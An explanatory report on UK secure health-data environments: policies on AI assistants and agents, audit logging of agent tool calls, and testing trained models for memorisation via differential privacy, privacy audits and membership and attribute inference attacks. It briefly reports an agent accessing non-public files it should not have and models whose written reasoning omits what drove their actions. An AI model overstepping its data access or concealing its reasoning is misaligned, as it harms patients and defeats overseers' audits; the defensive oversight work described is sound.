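The UK LLC rule, dated May 2026, seems to exclude any ordinary AI assistant, because language models are pre-trained. Genomics England's *Current ruleset on the subject of trained Machine Learning models* could allow one that passes review. HIC's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* prohibits AI tools from running persistently in the background, which would rule out an agent working unattended overnight. HIC reserves the right to monitor how people use these tools. NBER bases its ban on the nature of the data and the agreements that cover them. UK Biobank's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models* covers public AI services, so it does not settle what a researcher may do with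 a private model inside a locked environment.

These rules mostly cover whether someone may use a tool, and much less what the operator should record once an agent is working. SATRE does not mention agents, although version 2.0 recommends that groups of linked environments support common identities for machines as well as people. The University of Cambridge requires its own software developers to label AI-assisted code with the name of the agent and the version of the model. These labels would help an auditor examine the predictor's training code, but they wouldn't cover a query that an agent ran and never saved.

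Suppose a researcher asks an agent to find out why the predictor misses patients with sepsis. The agent runs 40 queries in three minutes, and one of them reads clinical notes that the project did not need. If the agent uses the researcher's account, the log will show 40 queries by the researcher. To reconstruct what happened, an auditor would need the following for each tool call:

- the agent's own account, and the person who started it
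- the model's name and version, and the instructions it had received
- the tool, and the exact query or code sent to it
- the dataset version, the number of rows returned and a fingerprint of the result
- whether software or a person approved, changed or refused the call
- the start and end times, and the earlier call that led to this one

The instructions and results may contain patient details, so this log must stay inside the environment. The operator also needs to check permissions before each call, because a daily review would come long after the agent had finished. In 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public Medicare files in Australia that it shouldn't have opened.

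Many agents also write out their reasoning as they work. This text can help an auditor find where a task went wrong, but the model generates it in much the same way as it generates an answer, and it is not a direct record of the calculation that produced the next action. Researchers have found models using a hint planted in a question without mentioning it in their written reasoning. Some products also show users only a summary of this reasoning. An agent could write that it was checking for missing blood results while its query also retrieved every patient's postcode. The tool-call log would show that the query retrieved the postcodes, so auditors should give the log more weight when it disagrees with the written reasoning.

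An assistant that sends its input to an outside company creates a separate risk. The UK government warns in *AI coding assistants for developers in HMG* that assistants may create unacceptable risks when developers build and run a service in a single environment, because the assistant could regularly pass secrets to its provider. A researcher using an assistant alongside live patient records faces a similar risk. Blocking internet access stops the assistant from sending data out, but the operator then has to host the model.

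### Accounts, intentions and learned patterns

A log shows which account was used, but someone other than the account holder may have been using it. In April 2026 UK Biobank, which holds genetic and health data on more than 500,000 people, found de-identified participant data for sale on Chinese websites (BioNews' *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations*). UK Biobank (2026) traced one of three listings to an approved project at Tongji Hospital in China. According to the project's lead researcher, a temporary employee who was not registered on the project had exported the data using a registered researcher's account. A log would have attributed the export to the registered researcher.

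UK Biobank responded by suspending access while it introduced a strict limit on the size of exported files. It also said it would monitor exports daily and expected to have an automated checking system around the end of 2026 (Digital Health's *Health data from UK Biobank listed for sale on Chinese website*). Daily monitoring is only a periodic check, unlike the size limit.

Even when the operator knows who was at the keyboard, they cannot tell from the log why that person acted. A query for the record of one 97-year-old patient looks the same whether the researcher is checking for a typing error or looking up a neighbour. Staff can ask the researcher for a reason and compare it with the surrounding activity, but they then have to judge whether to believe the explanation. Some actions, such as photographing the screen, leave no entry in the log. Eastern England accepts the risk of screenshots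 because it anonymises data before researchers see them.

Logs are also a poor guide to what a model has learned. Suppose the team trains the larger version of the predictor twice, and one model learns general signs of deterioration while the other memorises some patients' records. Both runs could read the same 200,000 rows, take about seven minutes and produce files of the same size. Their log entries would be almost identical, so the team could distinguish the models only by testing them.

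## Measuring memorisation of patient records during training

A model has memorised a patient's record if it behaves noticeably differently on that record than it would have if the team had trained it without the record. A team can measure this at least partly during training, but not from activity logs. The least demanding checks examine only the model's settings, while more demanding ones change how the model learns or insert thousands of test records.

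### Checking settings against limits

SACRO-ML is a free set of tools for checking models trained on confidential data. Its SafeModel component adds checks to standard types of model, as Smith, Preen and colleagues (2022) explain in *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments*. SafeModel covers decision trees, random forests, support vector classifiers and neural networks built with the Keras software. Researchers use SafeModel's version of the model and otherwise work as usual.

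Suppose the team tries a decision tree for the deterioration predictor. The tree sorts patients through a series of yes-or-no questions until each reaches an end point, called a leaf. The risk estimate at a leaf is the share of its training patients who deteriorated. A setting called min_samples_leaf fixes the smallest number of training patients a leaf may hold, and its default is 1. A leaf might therefore describe one patient aged over 95 with a heart rate above 130, and its estimate of 0 or 1 would be that patient's outcome. If the minimum were 20, a leaf with 20 patients, 7 of whom deteriorated, would give an estimate of 0.35.

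The environment's staff record their limits on training settings in a file that researchers can't edit, and can change them as new research appears. If the minimum for a setting is 20 and a researcher chooses 5, SafeModel warns them before training starts, so they can correct it without wasting computing time. Smith and colleagues reason that researchers should know some settings are risky but can't be expected to remember which ones.

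SafeModel also detects changes made after training. A researcher could train the tree with a minimum of 1 patient per leaf and then change the stored setting to 20 without retraining. The file would list a safe setting, but the tree's leaves would still describe single patients. When the researcher requests release, SafeModel produces a report for the output checkers.

At least one NHS environment, the Eastern England Secure Data Environment (SDE), has adopted SafeModel. Its *Eastern England SDE Researcher Model Disclosure Control SOP* (2026) includes the tool as an early check for settings that lead to overfitting or memorisation.

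These checks are quick because they ignore most of what the model has learned. If all 20 patients in a leaf died, the leaf passes the check, but anyone who knows that a particular patient is in that leaf learns that the patient died. A settings check is therefore most useful for catching obviously risky models early.

### Differential privacy as a running account

For neural networks, an environment can set a limit on epsilon, one of the two parameters of differential privacy. The standard definition, which Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023) give in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, compares a training program M on two datasets, x and x′, that differ by one person's data. The program is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

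P[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ

Epsilon limits how much one person can change the probability of any result. Delta allows for rare failures of that limit, and it has to be very small. With a delta of 0.00001, a program could publish each of 200,000 complete records with a probability of 1 in 100,000 and still meet the definition, even though it would publish two patients' records on average.

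The definition also limits membership inference. Let S be all the models that would lead an attacker to call a certain patient a member. The probability on the left is then the attack's true positive rate, and the probability on the right is its false positive rate:

true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

If the attacker accepts a false positive rate of 0.1% and delta is negligible, the limits are:

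| Epsilon | Highest possible true positive rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% |
| 2 | 0.74% |
| 4 | 5.5% |
| 8 | No useful limit (the formula gives 298%) |

Applying the same definition to the patients the attacker calls non-members gives a second limit, but at epsilon 8 it still allows a true positive rate of 99.97%. An attack on such a model might fail, but the mathematical guarantee no longer rules out a successful one, so an oversight body would need other evidence.

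The usual way to train a neural network with this guarantee is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). At each step, the program:

1. picks a random batch of records, including each one with probability q
2. calculates each record's gradient, the list of parameter changes that would most quickly reduce the model's error on that record
3. clips the gradient, shrinking it if its overall length exceeds a threshold c
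4. adds up the clipped gradients, and adds random noise with standard deviation σ × c to each parameter's total
5. uses the noisy total to update the parameters

Clipping limits how far any one record can move the model, and the noise hides the movement that remains. Each step still reveals a little, so accounting software keeps a running total. Steinke and colleagues give a simple version, which uses a related measure called Rényi differential privacy because its costs add up neatly. After t steps the total is

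t × ln(1 + q² × (e^(1/σ²) − 1))

Suppose the team trains on 200,000 admissions, with about 1,000 in each batch (q = 0.005) and σ = 1. Each step then uses about 0.000043 of the privacy budget. If the operator sets that budget at 0.5, training must stop after about 11,640 steps, or 58 passes through the data. By then, an attacker given equal numbers of members and non-members could be right at most 69% of the time. Accounting software would convert this into an epsilon of roughly 4 for a delta of one in a million.

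The operator can enforce the privacy budget by setting the software to end the job before any step that would exceed it. The privacy loss depends only on the settings and the number of steps, so the team can also calculate the final epsilon before starting. The running account is useful when plans change, for example when a researcher restarts a job or adds more passes. It should also include discarded versions. If the team trains 60 versions and picks the best, the data influenced that choice too, so an epsilon calculated for the winning run alone is too low.

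A patient may have several hospital admissions. If the program clips each admission separately, the stated epsilon applies to a single admission rather than to the patient. With a stated epsilon of 1, the guarantee for a patient with five admissions could be as weak as epsilon 5. The team can avoid this by combining each patient's admissions before clipping.

### What the protection costs in accuracy

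Clipping and noise both make it harder for a model to learn. Results on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, give a rough idea of how much accuracy is lost. Steinke and colleagues reached 78% accuracy at epsilon 8. Pollock, Shilov and colleagues (2024) reached about 91% without differential privacy in *Free Record-Level Privacy Risk Evaluation Through Artifact-Based Methods*, using half as many training images. The two teams used different networks, so differential privacy may not account for the whole gap.

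How much accuracy a hospital model would lose with differential privacy depends on the number of patients, the type of model and how rare the outcome is. The team can't estimate the loss from results on photographs, so it has to train the predictor with and without differential privacy and compare the two on held-out admissions.

That comparison should include small groups of patients, who are likely to lose the most. Suppose 100 of the 200,000 admissions involve a rare metabolic disorder. Patients with unusual features tend to have large gradients, and clipping removes 80% of a gradient that is five times the threshold. With batches of 1,000, the program would include one of these admissions only about once every two steps, but it adds the same amount of noise at every step. The model might learn almost nothing about the disorder. Overall accuracy would hardly change, since these admissions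 make up 0.05% of the data. A committee should therefore ask for the share of deteriorating patients the predictor misses in each group.

### Watching the model's error on each patient

A team that doesn't use differential privacy can still look for signs of memorisation in the model's errors, which training software measures as a loss. For a predictor of this kind, the loss on one patient is usually −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to what happened. For a patient who deteriorated, the loss is 0.11 if the model had estimated a 90% risk and 4.6 if it had estimated 1%.

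The simplest sign of overfitting is a widening gap between the average loss on held-out patients and on training patients. The software can calculate this gap after each pass through the data and stop training if it exceeds a chosen limit.

However, the gap is an average, so it can hide a few badly exposed patients. If the model memorised 60 of the 200,000 admissions and its loss on each fell by 2 as a result, the average training loss would fall by only 0.0006.

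Pollock and colleagues looked for these few records by saving the loss on every record after each pass, which produces a loss trace for each one. Their reasoning was that a model learns typical records early, so their losses fall quickly and stay low. An unusual record keeps a high loss for longer, and if its loss then drops, the model has probably memorised it. Their score for each record is the spread of the middle half of its losses:

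score = 75th percentile of the losses − 25th percentile of the losses

To test the score, they trained a network on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images for 100 passes. They then attacked the finished model with LiRA, a strong membership inference attack for which they had to train 256 extra models. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attack identified 2,435 training images. Loss traces needed no extra models, and they predicted well which images these would be:

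| Images flagged | Share of flagged images that LiRA identified | Share of all 2,435 images found |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% by loss trace | 92% | 9% |
| Top 5% by loss trace | 76% | 39% |
| Top 1% by final loss alone | 21% | 2% |

Picking images at random would give about 10% in the middle column, so the final loss was a poor guide. The loss at the end of training may just reflect how hard or easy an image is to classify, and the trace helps to separate this from memorisation. The method also worked on two other image collections, where 97% and 94% of the top 1% were correct, but it worked less well on a smaller network (79%).

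Training took 21.1 seconds per pass with the losses saved and 20.9 seconds without, a difference within measurement error. When the software had to run every image through the model again to obtain its loss, a pass took about 20% longer.

The score's main weakness is that it ranks records without showing how much risk is too much. Every model has a highest-scoring 1% of records, even if it has memorised none of them. Pollock and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principled way to set a threshold, and suggest that the average score might indicate a model's overall risk. Their own results give some reason to doubt this, because of the three networks they trained on CIFAR-10, the one with the highest average score was the least vulnerable to attack. An operator therefore couldn't set one limit for every type of model.

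The ranking is still useful inside the environment because it shows which patients' records to test first. The team could also remove the highest-scoring records and retrain. Pollock and colleagues note earlier evidence that this lowers the overall risk but can make some of the remaining records more vulnerable. In a hospital dataset, the highest-scoring records may well belong to patients with rare conditions, so removing them could make the model worse for similar patients.

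### Audits with inserted test records

The guarantee of differential privacy depends on the training program doing what the proof assumes. If a programmer clipped the average gradient of a batch instead of each record's gradient, or added too little noise, the accounting software would still report the planned epsilon. A privacy audit looks for such faults by attacking the training process and calculating the smallest epsilon consistent with the attack's success.

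The cautious attacker in the earlier example had a true positive rate of 6% and a false positive rate of 1%. The ratio of the two rates is 6, so epsilon must be at least ln(6), or about 1.8, before allowing for sampling error. For the indiscriminate attacker, with rates of 55% and 50%, the same calculation gives a lower bound of only about 0.1.

Older audits trained a model hundreds or thousands of times, with and without one chosen record. Steinke and colleagues reduced this to a single training run by testing many records at once:

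1. The auditor prepares test records, known as canaries, and flips a coin for each to decide whether to include it in the training data.
2. The team trains the model once.
3. The auditor gives each canary a score for how strongly it seems to have influenced the model.
4. The auditor guesses that the highest-scoring canaries were in the training data and the lowest-scoring ones were not, and makes no guess about the rest.
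5. The auditor counts the correct guesses.

If delta is negligible, the expected share of correct guesses can't exceed e^ε / (e^ε + 1), which is 73% for an epsilon of 1 and 98% for an epsilon of 4. Suppose the team claims an epsilon of 1 and the auditor gets 800 of 1,000 guesses right. If the claim were true, the auditor would average at most 731 correct guesses, and the chance of getting more than 770 would be below 5%, so the auditor can reject the claim. The result is consistent only with an epsilon of at least about 1.2.

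Steinke and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 canaries and an auditor who could see every training step. For theoretical epsilons of 1, 2, 4 and 8, the audit showed that the true value was at least 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5, respectively. At epsilon 8, the canaries lowered the model's accuracy from 78% to 76%.

These canaries were artificial gradients inserted directly into the training steps, so an operator would need control of the training code to copy the method. A simpler option is to insert whole records, such as invented patients with the wrong outcome, and examine only the finished model. In the image tests this gave weaker results, especially when the training data also contained many ordinary images, as a hospital dataset would contain many ordinary records. The invented patients could also teach a clinical model something false. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing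 with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) presents an improved attack for auditors who can examine only the finished model.

An audit can prove a privacy claim wrong but can't prove it right, because a low result may just mean that the attack was weak. Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2025) show in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* that even a perfect attacker can miss serious leaks in a single run. They identify three causes:

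- **Few people are exposed.** A program that publishes one randomly chosen record has no privacy for that person, but the auditor learns nothing about the thousands of others and has to guess.
- **The leak is rare.** A program might publish all its data once in 1,000 runs, and a single run will probably miss this.
- **Records obscure one another.** When a result combines many records, the auditor can't isolate the effect of one without knowing the others.

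In the researchers' own simulation of DP-SGD with a theoretical epsilon of 2, audits returned an average of only 0.49. This rose to 0.62 when they used eight canaries for each model parameter instead of one. They warn against using audits as a "fig leaf" for programs with poor privacy. For patient records, the most important cause of the gap is that a single-run audit mainly measures average risk, while data protection authorities assess the risk to each person.

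Auditors have since extracted much more information from one run. Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Let's Ask Gauss* that turning each canary's score into a yes-or-no guess discards information. They add up a canary's effect over all T training steps and divide by √T. The scores are then centred on zero for excluded canaries and on √T × q × c for included ones. With 2,500 steps, a q of 0.01 and a threshold c of 1, the difference is 0.5. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the auditor can't tell whether any single canary was included, but the averages of 2,500 included and 2,500 excluded canaries would clearly differ.

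At a theoretical epsilon of 8, the audit by Agrawal and colleagues gave a lower bound of about 6.7, compared with 4.7 for an audit based on a more detailed privacy measure and 3.3 for the method of Steinke and colleagues. If a coding error left a program with a true epsilon of 8 when the team claimed 4, a lower bound of 3.3 would be consistent with the claim, but 6.7 would expose the error. The stronger result relies on an extra assumption, that the other training records hardly affect the canaries' scores. Agrawal and colleagues found that this held in their experiments, but they too used CIFAR-10.

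### Which results arrive in time to stop training

Most audits give their result after training has finished. An auditor who repeats an ordinary statistical test after every training step adds another chance of a false alarm each time. Sequential tests account for this repetition, so they can be used during training.

*Sequentially Auditing Differential Privacy* (2025) reports a sequential privacy test for DP-SGD. The test detected programs without proper privacy protection before one training run was complete, and it did not flag the correctly protected versions. It runs in parallel for several values of epsilon, so it can also estimate the size of the violation. *Sequential Auditing for f-Differential Privacy* (2026) combines this approach with many canaries in one run. It detected the larger violations every time, and the audit ended sooner for larger violations.

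*Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) describes an audit that starts only after a model's release. The auditor compares records known to be in the training data with records known not to be. The method has to correct for other differences between the two groups that may exist. For example, if the excluded patients all came from a later, severe influenza season, the model might behave differently on them even if it had not memorised any patient's record.

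| Check | When the result arrives | Can it stop the run? |
|---|---|---|
| Settings check | Before training | Yes, if the operator blocks jobs that break the limits |
| Differential privacy account | After every step | Yes, when the budget runs out |
| Gap between training and held-out loss | After every pass | Yes, if someone has set a limit |
| Loss traces | Provisionally after several passes, fully at the end | Not reliably, because there is no agreed threshold |
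| Ordinary single-run audit | After training | No, but it can stop the release |
| Sequential audit | During training | Yes, when the evidence of a violation is strong enough |
| Zero-run audit | After release | No |

Any automatic stop should run in the operator's job system, since a researcher could delete it from their own code. If training stops because the privacy budget ran out, the team can keep the unfinished model, because the guarantee covers every step taken so far. If it stops because a sequential audit found a violation, the model already holds more information about its training patients than the team claimed, and the operator should treat it as having no privacy guarantee.

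## Testing a trained model before it leaves the environment

Suppose the team has trained the larger version of the deterioration predictor, a neural network with 12,301 parameters, and wants to take the model file out of the environment. The team trained it without differential privacy, so no mathematical guarantee limits what the file reveals about the 200,000 admissions, and the output checkers have to rely on documents and tests.

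Much of the British work on this step began with GRAIMATTER, the project behind DARE UK's 2022 green paper. DARE UK's *GRAIMATTER developing guidelines for the safe deployment of artificial intelligence models* describes an eight-month project that brought together technical, legal and ethical specialists and held five public workshops. The project also produced software for attacking trained models. A later project, SACRO, added more attacks, some modelled on checks that staff already ran on tables, and the software is now part of SACRO-ML.

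### What the team submits

The Health Informatics Centre in Dundee describes its procedure in *Disclosure control of AI/ML models*. The centre may ask a team to complete a triage form at the start of the project, and the team updates the form when it asks to export a model. Staff then carry out two reviews.

In the first set of checks, staff discuss the risks with the researcher, confirm that the user agreement is signed and current, and examine how the team pseudonymised the training data and derived new variables from it. They also look at ethical approval, the data protection impact assessment and any third-party contract.

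In the second review, a technical expert attacks the model and writes a report estimating the risk of someone recreating the source data. The team answers questions about the model, such as its file size and its area under the curve (AUC), which measures how well the model separates patients who deteriorate from those who don't. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

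Good documentation makes the check faster. HIC's *Guidance on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models in our TRE* suggests that teams explain each processing step, their settings, and whether anyone could reverse an aggregated input. For example, a patient's average potassium level over a day reveals the actual test result if the patient had only one blood test that day.

For the predictor, a complete submission would contain:

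- the model file, the training code and the settings
- a list of which admissions the team used for training, which stays inside the environment
- the model's performance on training and held-out admissions
- a statement of who will receive the model and what they will do with it

Checkers need the list of training admissions because a membership test requires known members and known non-members. Smith and colleagues explain that SACRO-ML can also work from saved predictions, so checkers can test a model written in a programming language the tools don't support.

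HIC's experts carry out what they call a white-box attack, with full access to the model and its parameters. A black-box attacker can only send queries and study the answers. White-box access is the right assumption for a model file that will leave the environment. Someone could also deliberately use a model file to take data out, so checkers need to review the code and the file as well as the attack results.

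HIC warns that these requests often take longer because they involve several of its teams. It treats a transfer between two projects inside the environment as an exit followed by an entry. It also reserves the right to refuse any model.

### The likelihood-ratio test

Carlini and colleagues introduced the likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, in 2022. SACRO-ML includes it to represent the strongest current membership attacks.

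A confident prediction is weak evidence of membership. The predictor might give a patient's true outcome a probability of 95% because it memorised that patient, or because the case was easy. LiRA separates these two explanations by using comparison models, some trained with the patient's record and some without it:

1. The software trains many models of the same type, each on a random half of a pool of records. Any one patient is therefore in the training data of about half the models.
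2. For each comparison model, it takes the probability p that the model gives to the patient's true outcome and converts it to a score, ln(p / (1 − p)). The conversion spreads out probabilities close to 0 or 1.
3. It fits one bell curve to the scores from models trained with the patient, and another to the scores from models trained without.
4. It calculates the same score for the model awaiting release, and divides the height of the "with" curve at that score by the height of the "without" curve.

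A ratio well above 1 suggests that the patient was in the training data. Suppose the predictor gives two patients' true outcomes a probability of 95%, which is a score of 2.94, and each bell curve has a standard deviation of 1:

| Patient | Typical probability without the record | Typical probability with the record | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare combination of results | 62% | 92% | 18 |
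| Ordinary pneumonia | 92% | 93% | 1.04 |

The model gives the same answer for both patients, but only the first is exposed, because a model trained without the first patient's data would rarely be so confident.

The checker runs the test on every available record, chooses a threshold that gives a low false positive rate, such as 0.1%, and measures the true positive rate at that threshold.

The main drawback of this test is the computing time it needs. If one training run takes seven minutes, training 256 comparison models (the number Pollock and colleagues used for their image tests) one after another takes about 30 hours. For a network that needs two days of training, the same test would take about 17 months. Checkers can run jobs in parallel or train fewer comparison models, but fewer models give less evidence about where each bell curve lies.

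### The worst-case membership test

Operators can't know what attacks people will invent after a model leaves the environment. Smith and colleagues therefore added a test that gives the attacker the list of people in the training data, which no outsider should have.

The software runs the training records and the held-out records through the model and collects its predictions. It then trains a second model, by default a random forest, to identify from those predictions which records were used for training. If the second model can do this reliably, the predictions leak information about which records were in the training data. The test needs no comparison models, so it takes much less computation than LiRA for a large network.

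Smith and colleagues describe the result as an upper bound on the risk, stronger than the bound from an attacker who knows every training record except the one in question. This seems too strong as a general claim because, although the test assumes the worst case for what the attacker knows, the attack still depends on the information given to the second model. In the table above, both patients received a probability of 95%. A second model given only that probability can't distinguish them, while LiRA can because it estimates how hard each case is. An operator with the resources for both tests should run both, since a good result on the less resource-intensive one doesn't make LiRA unnecessary.

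### The attribute test

A model can reveal whether a patient's record was in its training data, but an attacker who already knows most of a patient's record might also use the model to infer the rest, which is called attribute inference.

SACRO-ML tests this by hiding one input at a time. Suppose the attacker knows 19 of a patient's 20 inputs but not whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. The software tries both answers, and the predictor is 97% confident with "yes" and 81% with "no". If the checker has set a threshold of 90%, the software guesses "yes". If no answer stands out, or the best one falls below the threshold, it records "don't know".

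For a numerical input such as heart rate, the software tries a series of values. It guesses only if a single unbroken range of values gives the highest confidence, and counts the guess as correct if that range lies within 10% of the true value. For a true heart rate of 100, the range would have to fall between 90 and 110.

Some correct guesses are unavoidable, because a useful model has learned how symptoms and diseases go together. The test therefore compares the training records with records the model has never seen:

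attribute risk ratio = share of training records guessed correctly / share of test records guessed correctly

A ratio of 1 means the model helps an attacker equally with people inside and outside the training data, so it has learned something general. Smith and colleagues count a model as leaking only if the ratio is above 1. The results for the predictor, with 200,000 training records and 50,000 test records, might look like this:

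| Hidden input | Training records guessed correctly | Test records guessed correctly | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 12.0% | 11.8% | 1.02 |
| Chronic kidney disease | 9.0% | 6.0% | 1.5 |
| HIV infection | 0.20% | 0.05% | 4.0 |

The result for age is no cause for concern. The excess for kidney disease is 3 percentage points, or about 6,000 training patients. The excess for HIV is only about 300 patients, but each could suffer much more from disclosure. The HIV ratio is also the least certain, since it is based on 25 correct guesses among the test records. A single cut-off would work badly for these three inputs. Smith and colleagues intend checkers and researchers to discuss the separate ratios, because some attributes are more sensitive than others.

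Each ratio is an average over all patients, so a ratio of 1.02 for age could hide a much higher one among patients over 95. Checkers should ask for results by group when the groups are large enough to measure.

### What an average can hide

Suppose a checker runs LiRA on 50,000 members and 50,000 non-members. The attack has a true positive rate of 2% at a false positive rate of 0.1%:

- 2% of 50,000 members gives 1,000 correct identifications
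- 0.1% of 50,000 non-members gives 50 false ones
- 1,000 of the 1,050 people identified were really in the training data, a precision of about 95%

The attack gives no useful information about the other 49,000 members. If the software classifies all unidentified people as non-members, its overall accuracy is 51%. The attack's AUC is also about 0.51 if it can only guess about those people. As with the cautious attacker in the earlier example, neither average reveals the breach.

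According to Smith and colleagues, the habit of reporting averages comes from researchers who work outside these environments and don't know how output checkers work. A checker looks at every cell in a table and would not approve one that described a single patient, even if the average cell described 500.

The 95% figure, by contrast, can overstate the risk, because it assumes that members make up half of the people the attacker tests, which is unlikely outside a laboratory. If the attacker tested the 50,000 members along with 5 million other people, the same attack would produce 5,000 false identifications, and its precision would fall to 17%. The attacker could do better by testing only people already likely to be members, such as known patients of one hospital. As well as reading the rates, a checker should therefore ask who could plausibly attack the model and what they would already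 know.

Low false positive rates are also hard to measure. If the operator has set aside only 1,000 records, a rate of 0.1% is one false identification, and one unusual patient could double the measured rate or reduce it to zero. At the same rate, 50,000 records would produce about 50 false identifications, which gives a much steadier estimate.

The exposed patients are often the easiest to recognise. *Perspectives & Recommendations on the Development of Safe AI in Sensitive Healthcare Data*, by Hotchkiss, Squires and colleagues, gives the example of a man in an anonymised dataset whose sex, year of birth, marital status and postcode district are known. The likelihood of identifying him is 6% if he has never married and 93% if he is in a same-sex partnership. The calculation is about datasets, not models, but a man in a same-sex partnership would also be easier to recognise in anything a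 model revealed.

### Models trained on whole health records

The predictor gives one probability for one outcome. Generative models such as Foresight produce a sequence of medical events, so checkers also need to test whether a model can reproduce part of a real patient's history.

A simple test is to give the model the start of a training patient's record and compare what it generates with the rest of the record. Correct answers don't prove memorisation. A model can predict metformin after a diagnosis of type 2 diabetes because it has learned that metformin is a standard treatment. The result is more worrying if the model correctly predicts a rare diagnosis for a training patient but fails on similar patients it has never seen.

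In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025), Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues developed tests of this kind for models trained on structured records, which contain coded diagnoses, drugs and test results. Some tests examine the events a model generates. Others examine its embeddings, the lists of numbers it uses to represent each patient, because an embedding can reveal information even when the generated events don't. All the tests are black-box, so an outside body could repeat them without access to the model's parameters.

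They ran the tests on a publicly available model and found that an attacker who already knew more about a patient could extract more. They emphasized how realistic and how harmful a leak would be. An attacker who must first supply a dozen dated laboratory results already has much of the record, so the practical risk is small. Revealing an HIV diagnosis is worse than revealing an age. This helps a checker rank leaks, but how much knowledge to assume depends on the attacker, since a patient's relative or employer may know far more than a stranger.

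In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025), Li and colleagues found that language models memorised training text under every method of adapting them to medicine that they examined, including training on hospital records. The text the models repeated included useful material such as clinical guidelines, standard wording from document templates, and sensitive patient content. Simply counting repeated passages would not distinguish between the three.

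Hotchkiss and colleagues point out that a brain scan is distinctive enough to link a person across two datasets, even after software has removed the face. If a model reproduced such a scan, the image could therefore identify the patient even without a name or a date.

These studies show that memorisation can be measured in models of health records, but they don't establish a rate that an operator could apply to its own model, because the amount depends on the data, the model's size and the training. LiRA would also take a lot of computation for a model like Foresight, because each comparison model would have to be trained separately on tens of millions of records.

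### The VISTA trial in eastern England

VISTA was a publicly funded trial of SACRO-ML and other tools in a working NHS environment. According to DARE UK's *VISTA*, Cambridge University Hospitals led the project, which received £393,725. The trial took place in the East of England environment. NHS England's *Eastern England Secure Data Environment* reports that that environment merged with the East Midlands one on 1 February 2026 to form the Eastern England environment.

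The project produced forms and procedures as well as a technical trial. The VISTA toolkit includes a questionnaire for researchers, a risk assessment form for reviewers and a registry of approved models. Reviewers use these from the first application onwards, so they can ask about the data and safeguards before the team has spent months on training. Under the Eastern England Secure Data Environment procedure, researchers then document the model's purpose and training and supply the required files. Output checkers use the SACRO-ML results to decide whether to release the model, send it back for revision, or reject it as too risky.

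Slides from a July 2026 webinar, published by DARE UK (2026), report that the tests took a long time to run, were complicated to set up, and let staff see little of their progress. A checker who doesn't know whether a job will finish in an hour or a week can't give the research team a release date. Staff may also be unable to tell a slow test from one that has failed.

In a report on the work, Clarke concludes that safety checks can fit into real research without disrupting analysis, but that the guidance and introductory materials need improvement. Long running times are consistent with this if the tests mostly delay the model's release rather than the analysis before it.

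The published results are a weak basis for judging how well the tests work. DARE UK's *VISTA accelerating the safe use of AI in health data research*, written during the project, says the team piloted SACRO-ML with sample models and had identified test cases in heart failure and cardiometabolic disease. According to the final project page, the team "safely trained and exported outputs from AI and machine learning models", which is not quite the same as exporting the models. The slides don't give the number of models, their test scores or the running times. The trial is good evidence that a team can install the tools in an NHS environment and build a decision process around them, but it provides much less evidence that the process separates safe models from unsafe ones.

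Checks on ordinary results progressed further. DARE UK reports in its slides that semi-automated checking made reviews of routine descriptive statistics more consistent, though complex outputs still needed manual review. The same slides describe AIRR-BRIDGE, a project that is adding SACRO-ML to large AI workloads on real health data. The project should show more clearly whether the tests are practical for bigger models.

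Some environments elsewhere in England have not reached this stage. BNSSG ICB's *Secure Data Environment (SDE) Policies and/or Procedures* (2026), a reply to a freedom of information request, said in May that the South West environment had no live projects yet and expected to develop its export procedures from pilot projects over the following six months.

### RELEASE-AI

Operators have mostly written their own procedures, so a team could face different requirements in Dundee and Cambridge. Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues (2026) propose a common framework in *How to safely RELEASE-AI models*. The framework's six phases are design, governance, development, evaluation, disclosure control and release.

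The framework contains 28 practical statements. Each has a priority of Must, Should or Could, so an operator with few staff can start with the Musts. Each also names the role responsible, such as the researcher or the environment's operator. Naming a role matters because Hotchkiss and colleagues found in their workshops that most researchers didn't know what risks their models posed, while data owners felt they lacked the expertise to assess AI projects and relied on the operator. Participants agreed that researchers, data owners, operators and funders should share responsibility, but sharing it can leave nobody assigned to a particular check.

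RELEASE-AI also sorts projects into tiers according to how likely an attack is and how much harm a leak could do. For example, a model that predicts hospital length of stay and is used by a few approved researchers would be low on both. A downloadable model trained only on patients with HIV would be high on both and would justify the full set of tests. Tiers let an operator concentrate its limited computing time and expertise on models like the second.

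An earlier poster on the framework, *Practical guide to Artificial Intelligence risks and mitigations for Trusted Research Environments* (2025), offers a quicker first step. Staff place a model in one of a few groups by the type of output it produces, and the group determines what to do next. Some models store training records, so a simulated attack would only confirm what checkers already know. For these models, the team must either anonymise the training data or let trusted users query the model through a controlled service. For other groups, only simulated attacks can estimate the risk.

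The framework recommends SACRO-ML, a tool that several of the framework's contributors built. They know the field well, but their recommendation is not an independent test of the tool.

### Four possible decisions

After reading the reports, the operator can release the file, allow access through restricted queries, keep the model inside the environment, or refuse export without arranging any other access.

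| Decision | Who can use the model | Main remaining risk | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release the file | Anyone who receives a copy | New attacks, which the operator can't stop | Extensive testing before release |
| Restricted queries | Permitted users, who receive only predictions | Attacks through permitted queries | Running a secure service for as long as people need the model |
| Keep inside | Approved researchers in the environment | Misuse by an approved user | Outside teams must apply for access, and use in patient care is difficult |
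| Refuse | The original team, while its project lasts | Disclosure through other exported results | Nobody else can check or use the model |

If a model fails a test, the team can simplify it, use stronger privacy protection and apply again. However, if the team keeps adjusting the model until it passes, the model may resist one attack but remain open to others. Operators can reduce this problem by keeping their reserved records secret and varying the tests.

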